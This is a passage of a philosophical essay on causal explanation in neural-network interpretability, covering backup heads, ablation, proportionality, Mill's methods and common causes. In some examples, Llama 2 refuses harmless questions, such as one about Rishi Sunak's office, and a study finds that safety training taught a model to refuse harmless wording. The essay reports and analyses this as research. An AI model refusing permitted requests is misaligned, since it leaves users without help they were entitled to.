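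Albantakis and colleagues object that researchers have repaired these definitions one counterexample at a time, mostly with simple yes-or-no cases, which gives little reason to trust them in networks where nobody has clear intuitions. Their own account averages over all possible states of the rest of the system and gives each cause a strength. This avoids having to choose what to hold fixed, but it makes the cause of one output depend on many states that did not occur.

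### A backup head

The but-for test fails in cases philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though it obviously broke the bottle.

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small work similarly. In a simplified model, let $N = 1$ if the name mover head copies "Mary", $R = 1$ if the backup head has the information it needs, $K = 1$ if the backup head copies the name, and $Y = 1$ if the network outputs "Mary":

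$$K = R \wedge \neg N, \qquad Y = N \vee K.$$

On an ordinary prompt $N$ and $R$ are both 1, so $K = 0$ and $Y = 1$. Ablating the name mover sets $N$ to 0, but $K$ then becomes 1 and $Y$ stays at 1. Under the modified definition, we can hold $K$ at its actual value of 0. Setting $N$ to 0 then changes $Y$ to 0, so the name mover's copying is an actual cause. The backup head's readiness is not an actual cause, because the name mover is still copying the name when $R$ is set to 0, so $Y$ does not change whatever we hold fixed.

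Researchers can run this test on the real network by recording the backup heads' outputs on the original prompt and holding them at those values while ablating the name movers. An ordinary ablation lets the backup heads' outputs change, so it measures how well the network performs without the name movers. Both results are useful, but only the test with fixed outputs shows what the name movers did on that prompt.

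### Causes that ablation misses

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers take counterfactual accounts of causation for granted and therefore miss redundant causes, like the two inputs of the OR unit. The same problem arises with continuous values. Suppose two neurons feed a unit whose output is $\sigma(6a_1 + 6a_2 - 3)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ levels off near 1. The output is almost exactly 1 with both neurons active, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Ablating either neuron alone lowers the output by only about 0.05, while ablating both lowers it by 0.95. A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time and keeps only those with an effect of at least 0.1 would discard both.

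It isn't clear how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet found two simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. He also noted that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component can still be detected. The known examples, such as backup heads, are cases of preemption.

In cases of preemption, Mueller expects simple ablation to find the component that caused the output but not its backup. This holds only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, as in the equations above, ablating the first component doesn't change the output, so the search finds neither. Missing the backup is a mistake only for some purposes. An explanation of this output can omit the backup head because that head did not cause it. But a description of how the network performs the task must include the backup to predict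 correctly what happens when the name movers fail.

Testing combinations of components would find redundant causes, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests searching greedily and injecting high activations where a component is normally inactive. With the OR unit, switching on either input when both are off turns on the output, so two tests reveal both inputs. However, these tests show that each input can turn on the output, but not that it did so on the original prompt.

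Mueller's other concern is chains of dependence. A hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Lewis counts the boulder as a cause of the survival because a chain of dependence connects them. The modified definition does not, because the hiker survives without the boulder whatever else one holds fixed.

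People can easily make the same mistake with attribution graphs because they read them as chains. The pruning step can make this worse because it ignores whether a path raises or lowers the output. A feature that lowers the output through one path and raises it equally through another would score highly, even if suppressing the feature had no overall effect.

Keeping only components that affect the output leaves out too much. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One of its features promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit did not show what activated that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers led to features for sequences of numbers, which led to features for increasing sequences. These steps explain how the network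 recognised the list, but they were missing from the first circuit because its components had been selected by their effects on the output.

### Computing the causes of a prediction

Beckers applies actual causation to predictions that people want to act on. In one example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. The bank refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. The applicant would need an income of just over 100,000 if savings stay fixed, but just over 85,000 if savings grow with income. Both answers are correct, so an explanation has to specify what is held fixed, just as an ablation study should specify whether the outputs of later heads were allowed to change.

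Beckers also defines an actual cause differently, roughly as part of a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the outcome, where some alternative value would not have served as well. Consider an applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000, either of which is enough for the loan. For Beckers, having an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of the approval, because the higher income guarantees the loan whatever the savings and the lower one does not. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, income is only part of a cause, because no reduction in income alone would lead to a refusal. An applicant who plans to spend the savings needs Beckers's answer, while someone asking whether a lower income would have changed the decision needs the Halpern–Pearl answer.

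Finding actual causes exactly takes a lot of computation. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value or respond freely, so $n$ variables allow up to $3^n$ combinations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a faster exact method for networks whose yes-or-no inputs influence one another in known ways.

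The method starts with the smallest candidate causes. For each one, it calculates bounds on the output that cover every choice of which other variables to hold fixed. If the prediction can't change within those bounds, the method rejects all the choices at once. If the prediction must change, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the method splits the choices into two groups and repeats the calculation.

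In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5. Changing "high expenses" to "no" lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only because the definition lets us hold another input fixed. If the applicant's cashflow had not been negative, the assumed equations would have changed the value for unsecured exposure, which would have kept the score high.

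In tests on artificial problems, Strobel and colleagues found all the causes within a three-minute limit for every problem with up to 28 variables, with a median time of 34.5 seconds at 28 variables. Every run with 34 variables timed out. Exhaustive search could handle only up to 20 variables. Of the completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that returns a single cause would often give an incomplete answer. Another 18.3% had no cause. This can happen because the outcome being explained was that the output stayed within 0.3 of its actual value, and sometimes no allowed change moved it further than that.

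They also examined a network that flags households in a US food-assistance programme for checks on benefit errors. The median number of causes per household was 23. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were then spurious under the assumed equations. Even with a correct list of 23 causes, a caseworker would need to ask a narrower question, such as why the network flagged this household rather than a similar one.

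The size of the network mattered little in these tests, which used up to 8,160 hidden units. The main obstacle is the number of variables. Strobel and colleagues consider only inputs as causes, and applying the same search to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would involve up to $3^{144}$, or about $5 \times 10^{68}$, combinations. Heads also don't have yes-or-no values. Researchers who study internal components therefore have to start with a short list of possible causes, and they can't be sure that the list is complete.

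### Does a single cause need a law?

Some philosophers hold that every claim about a single cause tacitly relies on a general law. Carl Hempel's covering-law account explains an event by deriving it from laws and particular conditions. He compared a bare causal claim to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which is useful but isn't the treasure itself. Lewis replied that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure across the sea floor, where every coin is worth having though nobody will find them all. He added that earlier generations knew a lot about how things were caused, even though they seldom got the laws quite right.

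Donald Davidson's version is harder to answer because it does not require anyone to know the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, Davidson required strict laws to cover all singular causal interactions. But such a law may apply to the events only under a description different from the one used to name them. In *The Individuation of Events*, Davidson considers the common objection that striking a match is not sufficient to light it, since the match must also be dry. He answers that this particular striking was the striking of a dry match in enough oxygen. Events are sufficient only under some description, so someone can correctly name the striking as the cause without knowing the description that a law would need.

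The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* describes John McDowell's objection to the principle that there must be such a law. McDowell argues that materialism does not need the principle and that Davidson has no other reason for it.

Davidson's principle is easy to accept for a neural network, because the weights determine every output and are the same for every prompt. Halpern and Pearl likewise use equations that represent general mechanisms or laws to judge what caused a single event. But a researcher can learn what caused one refusal without knowing the law behind it, by changing a word in the prompt and running the network again.

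Even if the law is true, "coke" and "kill" may not share a feature or circuit, because the same weights could process them through quite different components.

Lewis extended the causal-history account to kinds of events by asking what their histories have in common. Struck matches all light through friction, heat and the release of oxygen, so one explanation covers them. He noted that the last stages of such histories may be much alike even when the earlier stages differ. A model's refusals could fit this pattern, with different routes leading to a shared direction near the output.

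## Explaining by what many cases have in common

Lewis began with single events and explained a kind of event by what the histories of its members share. Other philosophers begin with general patterns and hold that we explain an event by showing that it fits one. They disagree about what kind of pattern is required, so their accounts set different standards for a good shared-feature explanation of a network.

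### Laws

On Hempel's covering-law account, one explains an event by deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. *How can we trust opaque systems* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) uses the example of a flagpole's shadow. If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, trigonometry gives a shadow of about 17.3 metres.

An explanation of a refusal could have the same form. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along some direction exceeds 5. If the activation on one prompt is 8, it follows that the model refuses that prompt. By this standard, a shared-feature explanation is good if its generalisation has few exceptions and covers untried prompts.

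That standard is too easy to meet. One can also calculate the height of the flagpole from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Schuster and Boge add that a derivation can include irrelevant facts, such as the weather, and still be valid. In a network, a probe that detected every refusal would support a perfect derivation even if no later layer used the direction the probe reads.

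Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher have nevertheless applied Hempel's account to networks, treating the network's configuration as the law and the input as the particular condition. The derivation is then just a run of the network. Schuster and Boge doubt that a configuration of weights counts as a law. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, makes the more basic objection that fitting Hempel's form doesn't make an explanation good, because some poor explanations fit it too. That seems right here, since every output would get the same kind of explanation, that these weights turned this prompt into that reply. It wouldn't show what Llama 2's refusals about soft drinks and about Rishi Sunak's office have in common.

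### Unification

In 1974 Michael Friedman proposed that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, the kinetic theory explains several separate gas laws by assuming that gases consist of moving molecules. Philip Kitcher objected to Friedman's way of counting facts and proposed instead that we understand phenomena by explaining many of them with the same few patterns of argument. The patterns also have to be strict, because otherwise one as loose as "something made it happen" would count as explaining everything.

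In a network, a pattern shared by many cases might be a template with blanks, in which features for a city activate features for its state, and these combine with features for naming a capital to promote the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern for Dallas, and their experiment with California features suggests that Oakland fits it too.

How much the template unifies depends on how many tasks one considers. Suppose a network can give the state capital for each of 500 cities in 50 states. Memorising the answers takes 500 links, one per city. Going through the state takes 550 links, 500 from cities to states and 50 from states to capitals. If the network also answers nine other questions about each city's state, such as who its governor is, memorising takes 5,000 links, while going through the state takes 500 + 10 × 50 = 1,000. A Texas feature therefore unifies nothing if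 one considers only capitals, though it unifies a great deal across many tasks.

A unifying template can also be wrong about some prompts that it appears to cover. The template would give the right answer for a city even if the network had used a memorised link instead of the route the template describes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has both. Someone who cared only about unification would have no reason to check which route the model used.

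### Mechanisms

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that scientists often explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies their account to neural networks. A mechanism consists of entities (its parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they lead from set-up conditions to termination conditions. To find one, researchers break the task into smaller functions and work out which part performs each. They may then rebuild the mechanism to check their understanding.

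A good shared-feature explanation would therefore identify the parts, describe what each does and show how they together produce the behaviour on many inputs. Rabiza gives the example of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, as do Kästner and Crook in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Cammarata, Olah and colleagues traced these neurons back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Early filters that respond to edges feed into detectors for lines and slight curves, which feed into the curve detectors.

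To rule out that the neurons were responding to particular curved objects in the training photographs, the researchers showed the network artificial curves. The neurons responded whatever the colour and whether or not the shape was filled in. The researchers also set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their description, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Rebuilding the detectors this way is far better evidence than a derivation, because a description with irrelevant or missing parts would be harder to turn into working detectors.

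Not all mechanistic accounts favour shared explanations. Machamer, Darden and Craver required a mechanism to work regularly, but some later mechanists dropped this requirement. Stuart Glennan, for instance, uses "ephemeral" mechanisms, whose parts come together only briefly, to explain historical events. On that view, a per-prompt circuit could be a good mechanistic explanation even if the same arrangement of attention heads never occurred again.

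A stricter mechanist might object that a network isn't a mechanism, since it is a mathematical description that many kinds of hardware could run. Rabiza replies that an explanation can leave out the physical details and still be a useful "mechanism sketch". Such a sketch seems enough for most questions about a model's answers.

### Removing what makes no difference

Michael Strevens starts with a single event, but the resulting explanation is usually general. He takes a set of causal facts that guarantees the event, then removes or generalises each fact as far as possible while the set still guarantees it. The facts that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes this as a search for the most general cause that is still sufficient.

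Suppose the model from the earlier example, which refuses whenever its activation along some direction exceeds 5, has an activation of 8 on one prompt. A word for a drug contributes 6 and the prompt's urgent tone contributes 2. An explanation of the refusal can leave out the exact value of 8, because the model would have refused at any value above 5. It can also leave out the tone, because the word is enough without it. The remaining explanation, that a word for a drug pushed the activation above 5, would also apply to many other prompts.

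By this standard, a good shared-feature explanation gives the most general condition inside the network that still ensures the output. Researchers do something similar when they prune a circuit, but they usually remove whole components. They less often ask how much a remaining component's activation can change before the output changes.

### Sophie the pigeon

An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo supports generality more directly. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo holds that the target's being red caused the peck, and that it is false, or at least less good, to say that its being scarlet did.

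The argument depends on what would have happened with other targets.

| Target | Red? | Scarlet? | Does Sophie peck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crimson | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blue | No | No | No |

In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo defines one possible cause as "screening off" another if the effect would still have occurred with the first but without the second. Being red screens off being scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target. Being coloured doesn't screen off being red, because she wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. Being red is therefore proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes enough to produce the peck and nothing unnecessary.

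This explains a single peck. Red would still be what mattered even if Sophie never pecked again, and a person who heard only that the target was scarlet would not know that she would also have pecked at a crimson one. So even someone who cares about a single event may need a general cause to explain it properly.

The same reasoning applies to the question about a can of coke. If the model would also have refused the question with other words for drugs in place of "coke", then "the prompt contained a word for a drug" is a better explanation than "the prompt contained 'coke'". If it would have answered, the narrower explanation is better. A researcher can't tell which from the original prompt alone, so explaining even a single output requires trying other inputs.

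The argument also supports explaining a single output with features. The residual stream contains hundreds or thousands of numbers at each token position, and the full list would be an extremely specific cause of the refusal. If any other list equally far along the refusal direction would have led to the same refusal, the distance along that direction is the more proportional cause.

However, the argument doesn't show that a feature is a better cause than a word that activated it. Yablo compares a cause only with more and less specific versions of itself, whereas the word and the feature are successive steps. If causes had to screen off every later step, nothing could cause anything after a delay, because an intermediate step would always screen off what came before. A refusal direction in a late layer may screen off the word "coke", in the sense that activating the direction without the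 word would also produce a refusal, but "coke" can still be a cause of the refusal.

### How general is too general?

In a version of the case from Laura Franklin-Hall, Sophie would also peck if someone tickled her chin or electrically stimulated part of her brain. A preference for generality then seems to favour the absurd explanation that Sophie pecked because she saw something red, or someone tickled her chin, or someone stimulated her brain. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* also gives less contrived examples, such as the death of Socrates. It seems perfectly good to say that drinking hemlock killed him, although some other poison would have killed him too.

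One response is to prefer more natural properties, such as being red, to a miscellaneous list. Strevens instead requires an explanation to be cohesive, which means roughly that the different ways it could be true must all produce the effect through similar causal processes. This would exclude the explanation that combines red targets, tickling and brain stimulation, as well as an explanation of a class of outputs that combines two quite different circuits.

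Philosophers also disagree about whether a cause must be proportional to its effect. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that requiring this is a mistake. *Determining the mental to physical relationship* reads Yablo as holding that the target's being red and its being scarlet don't compete, and that in a sense Sophie pecks because of each. James Woodward's later view is that proportionality can permit a more general description without requiring one.

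Most of these objections do not undermine the case for general explanations. That case requires only that describing the color as "red" conveys something about the peck that "scarlet" leaves out, which is true even if scarlet was also a cause.

But the example doesn't establish that anything inside Sophie responds to red as such, which a shared-feature explanation requires. Her brain might have one group of cells for scarlet and another for crimson, each with its own connection to pecking. Red would still be proportional to the peck, because she would still peck at any red target.

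### Jade

In multiple realization, different underlying states or processes give rise to the same higher-level property. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that this makes higher-level explanations independent of lower-level ones. In Putnam's example, a square peg doesn't fit a round hole because their shapes don't match. A full description of the atoms wouldn't identify what matters, since square pegs made of other materials wouldn't fit either. Yablo similarly claims that if someone would still have winced had a different brain state realized their pain, then the pain is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is.

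Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we found that many samples of jade were all green, but then learned that every sample was jadeite, we would have no evidence about nephrite, and so no good reason to believe that jade in general is green. Kim concluded that if pain has very different physical realisers in different creatures, then it is like jade, and there would be a separate science for each kind of realiser rather than a single science of pain.

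The earlier example, in which 60 of 100 prompts depend on connection $a$ and 40 on connection $b$, has the same structure. Someone who examined only prompts that depend on $a$ might conclude that the whole task does, and would be wrong about 40% of the prompts. If ten prompts are drawn at random, the chance that all ten depend on $a$ is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But researchers often generate prompts from a few templates, and if every template produces prompts that depend on $a$, a thousand prompts would not reveal $b$ any more than ten would.

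Fodor replied that pain differs from jade because pains share a causal role, while jadeite and nephrite have nothing similar in common. Injury typically causes pain, and pain leads to wincing and avoidance. Generalisations about this role can hold whatever realises it, just as all mousetraps catch mice though some use springs and others glue. Fodor admitted that he didn't know why such different things should obey the same generalisations.

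Selection is one possible answer, which David Papineau has defended. Mousetraps are alike in catching mice because people discard the ones that don't. Training similarly penalises a network's wrong answers, whichever mechanism produces them. In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads and their backups can both supply "Mary", which training gives us reason to expect.

This answer also suggests a limit to the functionalist reply. Selection makes different mechanisms alike in what it selects for, but they can differ in everything else. We can reasonably expect two mechanisms for the same task to agree on prompts like those in training. We have much less reason to expect them to react the same way to an ablation or a very unusual prompt, just as spring traps and glue traps both catch mice but fail in different ways.

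Both sides are therefore right about different explanations. If several mechanisms complete sentences with the right name, "the model has learned to name the person mentioned only once" may explain all of the completions, and Kim's argument gives no good reason to reject it. But showing that different circuits have the same function doesn't support the claim that one circuit produces all the completions.

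### Philosophers on single predictions

Kästner and Crook accept that some methods are enough to explain particular outputs. But they object that researchers have relied on a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, with a different method for each situation, and that even many such explanations don't reveal how a system works as a whole.

Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which can classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. A heat map would correctly identify the label as the source of the mistake, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label and not on the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts similar ones with other objects and labels. As with Sophie, the more general explanation also explains the single case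 better.

Kästner and Crook's claim is convincing for heat maps, because networks with different internal workings can have identical ones. It is less convincing for newer methods. Per-prompt circuits do describe internal workings, and Franco and colleagues learned something about how GPT-2 small's mechanism varies with the order of the names by clustering many of these circuits. It is therefore possible to go from many single explanations to a general one, though the process may be slow and unreliable.

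Rabiza is more hopeful that one strategy can explain how specific inputs lead to specific outputs and perhaps also how the whole model works. Rabiza does see a difficulty for single predictions, based on Kathleen Creel's idea of run transparency, which is knowledge of how a program actually ran on particular hardware with particular data. A mechanistic explanation describes an abstract model and may omit these details. Attribution graphs and per-prompt circuits have less of this problem because they use the activations from the actual run. They still leave out the hardware, but that would matter only in unusual cases, such as when a rounding error decides between two almost equally likely tokens.

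Like Smart and Kasirzadeh, Räz classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Explaining a single output by means of the trained model is one of several types, and explaining how well deep networks in general handle new data is another. Räz is a pluralist and doesn't think one theory of explanation has to cover every type.

Räz also points out that if we fully understood the function that a model computes, we could deduce how any different input would have changed an output. We would then not need separate explanations of single predictions. We do need them because the function is usually too complicated for anyone to grasp. For the same reason, Räz denies that the complete history of an output, including all the training data, would be an explanation.

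An explanation of a single run can add to even a complete description of a model's behaviour. Someone who knew GPT-2 small's answer to every possible prompt still wouldn't know that its name mover heads copied the name.

The least room for single predictions is in the definition of mechanistic interpretability by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require four things of an explanation:

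- It concerns the model itself and not a larger system built around it, such as a chatbot with tools.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It follows the causal process step by step, without gaps.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

The third requirement rules out explanations that only cite a law, such as saying that a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated. Saying that the rod expanded because its atoms vibrated more and moved further apart would meet the requirement.

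Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation of a network should explain how it generalises from its training data to new inputs. They measure an explanation by how closely the intermediate steps it describes match the network's activations over a distribution of inputs. This measure allows a distribution containing only one prompt, but a recording of the activations on that prompt would then match perfectly and explain nothing. The measure works as intended only because they also expect explanations to compress what they describe, and with a single prompt there is little to compress beyond the details of one run.

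Because they restrict explanations to the model, the random draw that picks each token from its probabilities also falls outside the definition.

The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), leans further towards general explanations. It assesses sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and two other methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, and concludes that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general principles. This need not conflict with excluding explanations by law, because a step-by-step explanation can also draw on general principles, as the explanation of the metal rod does when it relies on how atoms behave when heated.

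Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that for each network and distribution of inputs there is one ideal explanation, which researchers try to recover. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the similar assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes can split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one scientist may study an organ and another the molecules in its cells, and neither description is the only correct one. If they are right, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer "Austin" could be explained well by a single Texas feature or by several narrower ones, and which explanation is better would depend on what someone wanted to predict or change.

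## The inference from a shared property to a shared cause

Whichever units researchers choose, a shared-feature explanation implies that the same feature was at work in each output it covers. Researchers usually infer this instead of checking every output. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. These outputs share a property, such as being refusals.
2. A certain feature is active when the property appears and less active otherwise.
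3. Changing the feature changes how often the property appears, on average.
4. Networks reuse the same machinery for similar inputs.

Therefore the feature explains the property in each of these outputs.

All four premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests, 80 because of one feature and 20 through some other mechanism. The feature is active on most of the refusals and on few other replies, removing it cuts refusals by 80%, and the network reuses it for 80 different requests. But it explains none of the other 20 refusals. The premises are therefore at best evidence for the conclusion, and its strength depends on the details of each premise.

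### What the cases have in common

The first two premises rely on what John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), called the method of agreement. One collects cases of a phenomenon that differ in other ways and looks for a circumstance they all share. *Mill's Methods of Induction* gives the example of people who have the same disease but differ in race, living conditions and most of their diet. If they otherwise share only a lack of fresh fruit and vegetables, that lack is probably the cause.

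Mill also explained how the method can fail. Suppose circumstances A, B and C precede an effect in one case, and A, D and E precede it in another. Only A occurs in both, so A looks like the cause, but C might have produced the effect the first time and E the second, while A did nothing. Mill called this possibility the plurality of causes. For example, many things can make a person selfish, so if two extremely selfish people have one thing in common in their upbringing, it need not have made either of them selfish.

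Refusals, like selfish acts, may not share a cause. A researcher who sorts replies by whether they contain "I can't help with that" will group refusals to assist a crime with admissions that the model doesn't know the answer, so the category, like jade, may cover quite different things. The best reply is that safety training rewards models for refusing many kinds of harmful request, which could lead them to process those requests alike, so the category isn't only the researcher's. This reply is less convincing for the question about Rishi Sunak's office, which Meta presumably never meant Llama 2 to refuse.

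Even if there is only one cause, the feature in the second premise may merely accompany it. Mill held that agreement can't distinguish a cause from "another effect of the same cause". Copi, in *Introduction to Logic*, gives the example of English villages, where those with more nesting storks have more babies. Villages with many newly married couples have more babies and more new houses, and storks prefer chimneys that other storks haven't used. Similarly, a feature for apologetic language might be active in nearly every refusal because the model has already begun to refuse. The natural way to check is to change the feature and see what happens, which is the purpose of the third premise.

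Copi also describes a "scientific drinker" who has Scotch and soda one night, bourbon and soda the next, and then brandy, rum and gin, always with soda. He gets drunk every time, so he swears off soda. He was right to look for a common cause, since there was one, and he applied the method of agreement correctly. But he could choose only from the factors he had identified, and he had not thought of alcohol as something the drinks might share.

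Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder can only choose from the features in its dictionary. If the dictionary has separate features for drugs, weapons and fraud but none for harm in general, the only feature active on every refusal might be one for questions users ask a chatbot.

A feature that is active on most prompts can also match a property by chance. Suppose a feature is unrelated to refusal and is active on 90% of prompts. The chance that it is active on all of ten randomly chosen refusals is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For an unrelated feature that is active on 20% of prompts, the chance is about one in ten million. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the requirement that the feature be less active otherwise.

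Mill's remedy for the plurality of causes was to collect many cases that differ as much as possible. If they have nothing in common except A, then either A is the cause or every case has a different cause, and the second possibility becomes less believable as cases accumulate. Once errors and a plurality of causes have been ruled out, more cases of the same kind, such as requests written from a single template, add nothing. The remedy is also weaker when other circumstances recur. If half the refused requests mention drugs and the other half mention weapons, two causes would be enough to explain the refusals, however many requests there are.

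### Changing the feature

The third premise draws on Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where it does not, when the two cases otherwise differ in only one respect. Copi objects that no two things differ in only one respect, so people have to judge which differences are relevant. Networks come unusually close to Mill's ideal, because a researcher can run the same weights on the same prompt twice and change a single activation in one of the runs. Changing one activation may still change more than one feature, however, because the directions of different features can overlap.

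Mill thought that the plurality of causes, the possibility that an effect has different causes in different cases, did not undermine the method of difference. If the effect occurs with A and not without it, then A was the cause or an indispensable part of it "in this instance, at least", even if other causes can produce the effect in other cases. Likewise, an ablation that stops one refusal supports a claim about that refusal, but a claim about each of 100 refusals needs a result for each.

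Researchers often report only an average. If removing a feature reduces refusals from 100 to 30, 70 refusals depended on it. The other 30 might have had a different cause, or a backup might have taken over when the feature was removed. An average is less informative for a graded measure such as the logit difference. A mean fall of 2 could be a fall of 2 on every prompt, or a fall of 4 on half of them and none on the rest. The earlier 60/40 example showed how a task circuit can hide such a split.

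Psychologists faced this problem when they studied learning. A group's average performance often rises smoothly with practice, but this does not show that each person improves gradually, as William Estes (1956) explained in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data*. Suppose each of five people gets every answer wrong before a certain trial and every answer right from that trial on. If that trial is the second for one person, the third for another, and so on up to the sixth, the group's averages on the first six trials are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average rises steadily, although each person goes from 0% to 100% in a single trial.

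A similar curve can arise when researchers add a refusal direction at increasing strengths and plot the share of requests that the model refuses. The share may rise smoothly even if each request has a sharp threshold, and some requests may have no threshold. The curve alone would not distinguish this from a feature that makes the model slightly more likely to refuse each request.

Estes still wanted to use averages. Researchers can test a theory about individuals by working out the average it predicts and comparing that with the data. For example, if everyone improves along a straight line, the average is also a straight line, so a curved average would count against the theory that they do. But a straight average doesn't show that each person improves along a straight line, because the average of the five abrupt learners is straight too.

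The best argument for averaging effects across prompts is that it reduces noise. Researchers could also reduce noise while keeping the prompts separate by measuring each one several times, for instance with different corrupted versions. They could then publish the spread of effects across prompts along with the mean.

### "Can cause" and "did cause"

A researcher can also change a feature by adding it where it was absent. If adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse to give a cake recipe, that direction can cause refusals, but refusals in ordinary use may have a different cause. Similarly, an injection of adrenaline can make a patient's heart race, but another patient's heart may be racing because of a fever.

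Let $F$ be the feature's activation, and let $Y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not. Adding the feature to a harmless request $h$ tests whether

$$Y(h) = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad Y_{F \leftarrow a^*}(h) = 1,$$

where $a^*$ is the value the researcher chose. To show that the feature caused the refusal of a particular request $x$, under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, one needs

$$F(x) = a, \quad Y(x) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Y_{F \leftarrow a',\, W \leftarrow w}(x) = 0$$

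for some other value $a'$, with a set of other variables $W$ held at the values $w$ that they really had on $x$.

Neither result implies the other. The feature might cause a refusal when a researcher sets it to 20 but never exceed 2 on real requests, which the model refuses through some other mechanism. Or the feature might have caused the refusal of $x$ only in combination with a second feature. Adding the first feature to the cake request would then not cause a refusal, because the second is missing.

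An extreme enough value of $a'$ can disrupt almost any behaviour, so it would be better to use a value that the feature takes on a similar request the model answers.

The experiments of Lindsey and colleagues on the capital of Texas include both kinds of test. Activating California features made the model answer "Sacramento", which showed that features for a state can determine which capital the model names. The evidence about what produced "Austin" on the original prompt came from suppressing features that were active on that prompt.

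The two claims still seem closely related, because the same weights operate each time. If adding a feature at its normal strength produces refusals on requests very similar to the one in question, the feature probably has the same effect when it reaches that strength without intervention. This reasoning doesn't apply to additions far above the normal strength or to very different requests, and the feature can't explain a refusal during which it was inactive.

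Under Mill's joint method, A is the only possible cause of an effect if the cases with the effect have only A in common and the cases without it have only the absence of A in common. Nobody can show that refusals meet this standard exactly, but the method suggests looking for refusals in which the feature is inactive. A single clear example would show that refusals can have another cause.

### When one cause is more likely than several

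The fourth premise makes one mechanism seem more likely than several before anyone looks at the particular outputs. Philosophers have also asked when a similarity between cases is itself evidence of a common cause.

Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), considered two lamps in a room that go out at the same moment. Both bulbs may have burned out by coincidence, but a blown fuse is more likely. In general, suppose that events $A$ and $B$ occur together more often than chance would predict and neither causes the other:

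$$P(A \wedge B) > P(A)\,P(B).$$

Reichenbach held that there is then a common cause $C$, which makes each event more probable and accounts for the correlation. Once one knows whether $C$ occurred, $A$ and $B$ are independent:

$$P(A \wedge B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C),$$

and likewise when $C$ did not occur.

Two refusals usually come from separate runs of the network, and a feature's activation in one run has no effect on the other. If the same feature causes both refusals, they have the same kind of cause but usually not a single shared one. Similarly, lamps in two houses can go out because each house has blown its own fuse.

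The two refusals do have the model's training in common. Xue and colleagues identified a common cause of this sort when they found that safety training also taught a model to refuse harmless wording. But one training process can build several mechanisms, just as one storm can bring down the power line to one house and flood the fuse box of another. The two refusals can therefore share a cause in training and still have different causes in each run.

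The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a similarity favours a common cause to the extent that it would be less probable if the causes were separate than if they were shared. In *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), he applies this to ancestry. The streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins are weak evidence that they inherited the shape from a common ancestor, because natural selection would favour it in any fast swimmer. The human tailbone is better evidence of common ancestry with monkeys, because it is useless as a tail and selection would be unlikely to produce it from scratch.

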